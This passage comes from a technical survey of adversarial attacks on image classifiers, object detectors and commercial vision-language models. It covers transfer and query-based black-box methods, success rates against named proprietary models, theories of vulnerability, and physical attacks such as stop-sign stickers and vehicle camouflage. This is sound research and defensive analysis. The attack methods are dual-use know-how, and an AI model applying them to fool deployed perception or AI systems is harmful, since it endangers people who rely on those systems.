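Examples made to fool one kind of model also fooled other kinds. Of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% and a decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model was used to make the examples. The decision tree was the easiest, at 47.2% to 89.29%. These ranges don't allow a fair comparison of the models used to make the examples, because the attack on decision trees changed the images far less than the other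 attacks did. A majority vote among all five kinds of model still misclassified up to 44.14%. Using several different models therefore gives only partial protection if they all receive the same altered image.

### Searching with queries alone

An attacker can also work without a second model by querying the target itself. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies these query attacks by what the target returns.

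If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and comparing the scores. A single gradient takes 785 queries for an MNIST digit, nearly as many as the 800 used to train a substitute for Amazon's model, and 268,204 for an ImageNet photograph. Practical methods use fewer queries. NES changes all the pixels at once in random directions and averages the results, while SimBA tries one direction at a time and keeps any change that lowers the correct class's score. Square Attack, the random search in the AutoAttack ensemble, is another of these methods.

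If the target returns only a label, most small changes to the input leave that label unchanged, so the attacker has to work at the boundary between two labels. Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target labels differently from the original, perhaps a picture of something else. It moves this image toward the original in small steps, keeping a step only if the labels still differ. HopSkipJumpAttack uses queries more efficiently by testing many small random shifts around a point on the boundary and using the returned labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.

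Such a search adapts to the real target, so its success does not depend on happening to choose a good substitute. But it has to start again for every image, whereas an attacker who has trained a substitute can use it for any number of images without querying the target again.

### Commercial vision-language models

Transfer attacks that need no queries have become a serious problem for proprietary vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a target picture, such as a market scene, and alters an unrelated photograph to make the model describe it as a market.

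The substitutes here are public vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match images with captions, is the usual choice. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write the problem as

minimise Σₘ Dₘ(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

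where each fₘ is a public encoder and Dₘ measures how far apart its two outputs are. The sum runs over several encoders because a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. The usual budget is 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, about a fifth of the ε = 0.3 in the digit experiments.

Much recent progress comes from making the perturbation less specific to the encoders. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that two heavily overlapping crops of one picture gave almost unrelated gradients, so they averaged the gradients of ten crops at every step. Jia and colleagues varied the picture's brightness and colour balance during the search. Without this variation, success against six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Nie and colleagues matched the pictures at several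 late layers of each encoder, not just the last. Using three public CLIP models, they averaged 77.1% success on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks that used the same three.

The table gives results on 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. The first five rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the other five from tests that Jia and colleagues ran in August 2026.

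| Target model | Best earlier attack in the same test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71% | 81% |

In both studies, another language model judged whether the description matched the target picture. Zhao and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.3 and Jia and colleagues set it at 0.5, so the two halves of the table are not comparable. A pass means only that the description was similar enough, which is a looser standard than matching an exact label. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, Zhao and colleagues reached a 97% success rate against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

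OpenAI's newer models seem harder to fool. The attack that Zhao and colleagues set out to improve succeeded on 98% of pairs against GPT-5 but only 40% against GPT-6 Astra, though the judge also changed between the two tests. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), attacks transfer poorly to commercial models because the gap between those models and the public substitutes is larger. In one series of tests against GPT-6 Astra, reducing the perturbation budget from 16 to 8 lowered the success rate from 68% to 44%, and reducing it to 4 lowered the rate to 13%.

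At a perturbation budget of 16, people who knew that some images had been altered identified 42% of the altered ones. More reasoning by the model does not reliably prevent the deception. Nie and colleagues found that it sometimes made the attack more effective, and Zhao and colleagues saw OpenAI's o3 point out suspicious artefacts in a picture but still describe the scene the attacker intended.

### A target the enemy cannot query

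An enemy cannot query a sensor system in the field at will, but may see how it reacts, for example whether a vehicle stops or a battery fires at a decoy. Each reaction reveals something like a label. However, even the substitute model that needed the fewest labels in these experiments took 800, for a task as simple as reading digits. An enemy is unlikely to collect that many in the field without the defender noticing.

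Captured equipment removes this obstacle, even if its weights are too well protected to extract. As long as the device still runs, the enemy can query it on a bench as often as it likes without the defender seeing the queries. The defender can retrain the model after a loss, but this may not be enough. In the experiment with separate training sets, many examples that fooled one neural network also fooled another that shared none of its training images.

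Even without a captured device, the enemy may have a good substitute in a public model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested an attack that hides parts of a picture and records how a model's description changes, in order to find the regions most worth altering. Across three commercial target models, the best success rate was 97% when they probed the target itself and 93% when they probed a public model and never queried the target. These are best cases, not averages, but they suggest that querying the target adds little.

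Jia and colleagues suggest that many vision-language models inherit weaknesses from the public encoders they are built on. By the same reasoning, a military system adapted from a public base model would be more exposed than one trained from scratch, because the enemy could download a closely related model. Besides everyday photographs, Zhao and colleagues altered overhead images of the ground, using the same general-purpose encoders. They succeeded on 93% of pairs against GPT-4o, 73% against Claude 3.7 and 97% against Gemini 2.5, all older models. None of these experiments used radar returns or laser scans, for which an enemy would probably find fewer public models to practise on.

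An attacker who cannot query the target also cannot check the result, so even with a success rate of 53% over many pictures, the attacker cannot know whether a particular picture will work. This matters less if the attacker can try many times or needs only some of many false objects to pass. A larger difference from field conditions is that the attacker in each of these experiments gave the model a finished image file. Ordinary processing of that file offers little protection, since JPEG compression lowered the success of Jia and colleagues' attack only from 85.5% to 80.3%. But an attacker outside the system does not control the file and has to make the change through the scene or the sensor.

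## Why are learned classifiers open to this?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no consensus on the cause after nearly a decade of proposals. A good explanation should account for why a crafted change fools a model when much stronger random noise does not, and why adversarial examples transfer between models with different designs and training data.

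### Many small changes that add up

The explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. A fast gradient sign step of size ε moves that score by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01, and the attacker changes each input by 0.01. Each change contributes only 0.0001, but together they move the score by 1. Random changes of the same size push in both directions and mostly cancel, so their typical total is about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

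Designers of deep networks favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The paper's main evidence is the success of the one-step attack, which treats the network as linear. The paper also reports that, in a control experiment, networks trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise. Random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction, so the networks learned little from it. On this view, adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights.

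A shift of 1 is not necessarily large. An ordinary image's score is also a sum of 10,000 terms, and if those terms reinforce one another, a shift of 1 may not change the label. Deep networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. Many are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces between an image and its adversarial version. The two images were on different pieces, and the network was significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the literal claim that the network is linear around each image. However, the pieces may still slope the same way overall, which would be enough for the one-step attack to work.

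### Errors where nobody tests

A different account comes from learning theory. In *SoK*, Papernot and colleagues use the "probably approximately correct" model of learning, which assumes that all inputs, during training and afterwards, come from one probability distribution D. A model's risk r is its average loss over D. Given enough examples, training finds a model ĥ that is nearly as good as h*, the best model of its type:

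P(|r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is a tolerance, not a perturbation budget, and δ is the chance that the training sample was misleading. Because the guarantee covers only average error, it does not limit errors on inputs that D almost never produces. It also no longer applies once an adversary replaces D with a different distribution.

Papernot and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this setting. They assume that an attacker is present with probability q, and that there is enough data for training to find practically the best model in some class, such as all linear classifiers. Let L be that model's expected loss on ordinary inputs. An attack is "α-effective" if even the model in the class that handles the attacked inputs best has an expected loss of L + α on them. Every model in the class, and every random mixture of such models, then has an expected loss of at least

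(1 − q)L + q(L + α) = L + qα.

If L is 0.02, α is 0.1 and the attacker turns up one time in five, the expected loss is at least 0.04.

The theorem rules out solving the problem by collecting more data or retraining on attacked inputs, but an effective attack is already defined as one that these remedies fail to stop. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such attacks exist, and they support their claim that these attacks are common with an illustration, not a measurement. The theorem also does not establish how small a perturbation can be or show that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Papernot and colleagues call that dichotomy false, because a classifier that was right about every possible input could not be fooled.

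The second theorem is more encouraging for the defender. If a richer class of models lowers the best achievable loss by at least β on every distribution, some model in that class has an expected loss below L + qα − β. But the attacker can cancel this gain by finding an attack that works against the richer class, and the defender needs more data to train a richer model without overfitting.

This account explains how a model with excellent test results can still have errors for an attacker to find, but not why those errors are so close to ordinary images or why separately trained models share them.

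### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these apparent errors come from patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

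meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses both kinds.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained new networks only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary ones. When the wrong labels were random, the new networks classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible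 content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The networks must have learned patterns from the alterations that also hold in real images.

The same group also built a training set that kept only the features used by a hardened network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that the weakness lies partly in the data. This account also fits the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn the same fragile patterns. Across five architectures, those that learned the most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by examples made on the original network.

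This is stronger evidence than the other accounts offer, because the theory predicted a result that would otherwise be very surprising. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups re-examined the work in the journal *Distill*, and even the initial sceptics replicated and extended it. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the commentators, constructed some that do not use these features. His examples did not transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

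Researchers still dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small patterns entangled with meaningful ones, so they look like nonsense only when isolated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness under only one training method, and proposes that a truly useful feature should also help under other methods. Either way, a defender cannot expect ordinary training to discard these patterns, because using them improves accuracy.

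### The geometry of many dimensions

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. If a region fills half of a high-dimensional cube, nearly all the points outside it are still very close to it, relative to the size of the cube. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for a simple artificial dataset. Any model with a given error rate, whatever its design, must have misclassified points within a certain average distance of the data. In that setting, even a small test error means there are errors close to the data, which the argument from averages could not explain.

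Later theorems extended the idea to broader kinds of data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one by Shafahi and others. It covers any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. The probability that an image of this class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a mean squared change of γ per pixel value, is at least

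1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where U is the greatest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If U stays bounded as n grows, this probability approaches 1, however small γ is.

Real images do not meet that condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the volume occupied by a class shrinks roughly as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The density U therefore grows so fast that the guaranteed probability falls below zero, which makes the theorem uninformative.

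Even so, the trend it predicts appeared when they attacked networks trained on the same pictures at different resolutions. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate fell about sixfold for photographs of food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to trace to the right generator. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total squared change rose even though the change per pixel fell. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

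### Crowded representations

The newest explanation is superposition, in which a layer of the network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. Activating one concept then slightly activates or suppresses others. An ordinary image activates few concepts, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can combine many small interferences into a large one.

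Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks whose task had a known right answer for every input. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the training inputs were uncorrelated, which let each network arrange its concepts differently, and 98% of the time when correlations forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

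The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other classes was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so overlap between classes in the final layer cannot be the main cause there. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis suggest superposition may be the primary cause, partly because adversarial training changed the amount of it in both toy models and a standard image network.

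These accounts are partly compatible. Fragile patterns in the data could explain what a network learns, superposition could explain how the network stores those patterns, and near-linearity could explain why a simple attack can exploit them.

### Ignoring a change that matters

A classifier can also fail by being too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies small changes that alter what an image shows but leave the model's answer the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the model still reads a 3. These invariance-based adversarial examples are the reverse of ordinary ones, which change the model's answer but not the label people would give.

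Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits, some by computer and some by hand, and asked 40 people to read them. They then tested a model that was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered by computer within that limit, the model agreed with people 63% of the time. On 50 altered by hand, it agreed only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the changes had turned many of the digits into different ones, so the original label was no longer right.

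Hardening made this failure worse, in addition to any loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. When changes of up to 0.3 per pixel led people to read a digit differently, an undefended network agreed with the new reading in 33% of cases, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed in none. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to using a norm to decide which changes should not matter. In one pair of altered photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same L₂ size as adding imperceptible noise. The researchers prove that constructing a distance that always respects the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

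Models hardened against large perturbations can still do well on ordinary tests because some of the features they use are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives large perturbations, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but the hardened models still did worse than the undefended one. The experiments used only MNIST because no other image dataset had models robust to such large changes. A system that watches for changes in a scene could have the same weakness, and an adversary could then make a real change that it fails to report.

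### Do people make the same mistakes?

Adversarial images can influence people too, although human vision is the usual standard for what a classifier should see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

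In some trials, the experimenters turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, to test whether it misled people merely by spoiling the picture. In others, neither answer was right, such as when people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks. Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. At 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, the changes were noticeable, but someone with time to look would still see the original object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reported that subtler changes also influenced people.

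Other experiments tested whether people can predict how a machine will label an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they reliably can, for images ranging from television-like static to photographs of solid objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. People and networks may therefore share some sensitivities without recognising objects in the same way.

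Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made a more demanding comparison. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four leading classifiers, all hardened against adversarial examples, confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. On pictures designed to split it from another classifier, each classifier predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority judgment of the other people who saw the picture predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

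The method partly determines this result, because when two classifiers disagree and a person must choose between their answers, the classifiers' agreement with people averages exactly 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, and in simulations a model that matched human judgment scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four classifiers did so, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

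Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other hardened classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures, which avoids this problem. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that measured as more robust did not agree with people more closely. The classifiers had learned different boundaries between objects from the ones people use. They had not failed at the task they were hardened for, because hardening tries to keep the label stable only within small neighbourhoods of natural images, and most of the pictures lay outside them.

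The comparison may still make people look more robust than they are. Reznik and colleagues could search for pictures that exposed a particular classifier's weaknesses, but nobody can yet run the same search on a particular person's brain. Individual people may have weaknesses that only such a search would find.

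## Can objects, paint or writing placed in the scene fool the system?

An attacker who alters a physical object cannot directly set the pixel values that a camera records. As the camera moves, the object's apparent size and angle change, so a pattern on its surface falls on different pixels in every frame. Sun and shade shift the colours, printers cannot reproduce some colours, the lens blurs fine detail, and the camera's software compresses the image. A system that processes video also has many chances to identify the object correctly before it acts. A perturbation computed for one exact set of pixel values can fail for any of these reasons.

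### What printing does to a perturbation

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured the loss with an office printer and a phone. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they knew. They then printed the altered images and photographed the printouts, holding the phone by hand roughly straight ahead of them in ordinary indoor light. Each test started from 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

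| Attack | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the prints |
|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps toward the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

On photographs of unaltered prints, accuracy was between 71% and 80%. The attack that was most effective on the digital files was therefore the least effective once printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the multi-step attacks depend on subtle adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing tend to erase. When they applied one distortion at a time by computer, changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the multi-step ones.

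An attacker can choose to print only the images that already fool the classifier with high confidence, but that confidence is a poor guide to whether they will still fool it on paper. With images chosen this way, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1% for the one-step attack. The same selection backfired for the least-likely-label attack, and the classifier identified 87.5% of the photographs correctly.

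*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and a newer phone, and identified the printer as the main obstacle. Ordinary digital perturbations did not survive printing. An attack that computed its loss from the classifier's predictions on the printed and photographed images reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, though the same perturbations worked poorly on the original files.

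### Averaging over many views

The general method for surviving such changes is expectation over transformation, which comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of attacking one image, the attacker describes the conditions under which a camera might see the object and looks for a surface that works well on average across them:

maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

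Here x is the original surface and x′ is the altered one. T is a distribution of viewing conditions, and t is one draw from it, such as a view from two metres away, tilted by ten degrees, in dim light. The classifier receives the image t(x′), and P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability it gives to the attacker's label, y\*. The last term penalises visible change. In that term, d approximates the colour difference people perceive, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

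In each round, a computer draws a batch of random conditions, renders the object under each, averages the gradients, and adjusts the surface colours slightly. The computer can calculate gradients through the rendering because, for a fixed pose, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant.

The logarithm heavily penalizes a pattern for each angle at which it fails. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.9 from one angle and 0.01 from nine others. Its average log probability is about −4.2. A pattern that gives 0.3 from all ten angles averages about −1.2, so the search selects it over the first.

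In simulation, Athalye and colleagues made 200 textures for ten kinds of object, each designed to make the classifier give a randomly chosen label. On average, the classifier gave that label in 83.4% of views. They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It called the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

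Making the attack work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible change. T is also only the attacker's guess at real-world conditions, and the attack may fail under any that the attacker left out. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues had to add camera noise, lighting effects and the printer's colour errors to T.

An adversarial patch uses the same kind of calculation but confines the change to one region and lets the colours there change freely. The patch is visible, but the attacker can print it and put it wherever it is needed. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes patches that hide objects from detectors or make detectors report them in the wrong place. Adversarial patterns can also be worn as clothing, where the surface is curved and moves. The patterned outfits in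 *AdvTiles* (2026) hid their wearers from a person detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles around the body. An earlier adversarial outfit worked well from some angles and badly from others, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The altered stop signs of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, are the best-known physical attack. The aim was to make a classifier read a real stop sign as a speed limit of 45. The objective adds two practical constraints to the averaging:

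minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*) ].

The mask M confines the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker cannot repaint the background. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. The average runs over many images xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ shifts and tilts the perturbation to match each one. Some were real photographs taken at different distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues expected simulated changes to miss some physical effects. They shaped the mask like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

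A set of black and white stickers produced the target label from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, at up to 40 feet. A second design, which looked like graffiti lettering, did so from two-thirds of them. The team then filmed the sign with a phone while driving toward it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, stickers succeeded from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

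Eykholt and colleagues had trained these classifiers themselves, and someone cropped every frame to the sign by hand before it was classified. With less careful cropping, the first classifier still misclassified the sign 90% of the time but gave the target label only 70% of the time. A car has nobody to crop its images, so it uses a detector, a model that searches the whole image for objects, draws a box around each and labels it.

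That difference started an argument. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reached the conclusion in its title using data that Eykholt's group had shared. The group replied that detectors had been outside the scope of its experiment, and later extended its method to a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts this history, describes a different attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera, so nobody has to touch the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition under real driving conditions.

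### Commercial cars

A successful attack on one car does not show how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands and tested three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one from Eykholt's group. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them, and on known models their versions did about as well as the originals or better. They designed the stickers on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

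Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs. With three attacks and two public detectors, this made 30 combinations, and Wang and colleagues tested each one in three drives. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between academic models. The other two combinations fooled the stop-sign function of the same car on all three drives. One used Eykholt's attack, which had transferred between academic models less than 20% of the time.

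Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Since such a car needs to detect a sign correctly only once, an attacker trying to hide a sign has to succeed throughout the approach, while one trying to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

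To calculate the effect, they divide the approach into m segments, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack works in a share fⱼ of the frames in segment j, the chances of success are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five segments, it hides a sign 3% of the time, because it must succeed in all five, but makes a false one appear 97% of the time, because it needs to succeed in only one. Applying the formula to measurements on printed signs lowered the calculated white-box success rate of Eykholt's attack from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another method that can do both was tested on unfamiliar models, where it succeeded 12.4% of the time at hiding a stop sign and 64.2% of the time at making one appear.

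The formula treats the segments as independent, although an attack that works at 20 metres is probably more likely to work at 15. Memory also cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that was fooled had it. The low speed may have helped the cars too. The tests took place at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit of the rooftop car park, which gives a car over 20 seconds to recognise a sign 50 metres ahead. Wang and colleagues did not try to make false signs appear to the cars, which is the more dangerous attack by their own analysis.

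### Camouflage on a real car

A vehicle is harder to disguise than a flat sign because a camera may see it from any side. Much of the evidence on adversarial camouflage comes from computer graphics, and results may not carry over even from one graphics program to another. *ACTIVE* (2023) took an earlier pattern that had hidden a whole car in its original images and rendered it fully in Unreal Engine 4, a game engine, where the detector found the car as usual. Researchers who go beyond simulation often use toy cars, as in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which put printed patterns on 1:24 scale models of an Audi.

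In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 in patterned matt film. They took 394 photographs of it outdoors, with and without the film, from all sides and from a rooftop. The table shows how often three detectors missed the vehicle before and after camouflage, in simulation, on a scale model and on the real car.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
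|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

In simulation, the camouflage hid the car from each detector about 60% of the time, but on the real car the highest rate was 17%. Tests on a scale model did not reliably predict the results on the real car. RT-DETR missed the camouflaged scale model nearly as often as the simulated car but almost never missed the real one. YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often with the camouflage than without it, although many more of its detections were wrong.

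The detectors also had more trouble with the plain vehicle in simulation and on the model than with the plain real car. Camouflage may have seemed more effective in those settings partly because the vehicle was already hard to detect without it.

The test did not use the best possible camouflage. The pattern was designed against an older detector, YOLOv3, and for a different car, so Di and colleagues had to stretch and cut it to fit the Peugeot and enlarge it with image-sharpening software. The windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered, which helped the detectors. A pattern made for this car might do better. The small differences are also uncertain, because the two sets of photographs were taken a week apart. Two other detectors missed the car slightly less often after it was wrapped, more likely because conditions had changed than because the film helped them.

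Fading light made the camouflage even less effective. In photographs taken from late afternoon to twilight, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time, probably because the camera still captured the car's outline but not the fine detail of the pattern.

### Vehicles seen from above

Di and colleagues also photographed the wrapped car from a drone. In these pictures, detectors labelled it a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. A drone's camera sees mostly the roof, which the film covered completely, and not the wheels or grille. Such mislabelling would matter for military camouflage, but the evidence is 26 photographs and some striking examples, without a miss rate.

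In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, a study partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the effect remains when the camouflage has to be practical. A fully optimised pattern needs an expensive vinyl printer and would cover the windows, so they tried leaving the windows clear, building the pattern from blocks about 15 centimetres wide, and using only five colours. They worked entirely in simulation, designing the camouflage in one renderer and testing it again in a more realistic one. The score is the share of detected vehicles that the camouflage hid, minus any it made newly visible.

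| Change to the vehicle | Renderer used for the design | More realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pattern | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Pattern with windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Windows clear, large blocks, five fixed colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random large blocks in five fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Altered body shape, ordinary paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that practical camouflage is less effective, and the first column clearly supports this. In the more realistic renderer, however, limiting the colours and detail did not reduce the effect once the windows were clear. Random blocks were almost half as effective as the optimised ones, although they had the advantage of covering the windows. Part of the effect may therefore come from making a vehicle look unusual, which requires no knowledge of the detector. Changing the body shape worked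 best in the more realistic renderer, but the changes were large enough to make the vehicle expensive to build and awkward to drive.

The detectors in these tests were trained on synthetic images. On real aerial photographs, their average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was between 50% and 63%. Versions trained on real photographs exceeded 80% and might be harder to fool.

Newer work also tries to hide the vehicle from people. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses an image editor to make a vehicle resemble its surroundings while lowering the detector's score. It reports that the attack transfers to unfamiliar detectors and to the physical world, but the method edits flat images and does not model the vehicle's shape, materials or changes in viewpoint.

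### An umbrella that draws in a drone

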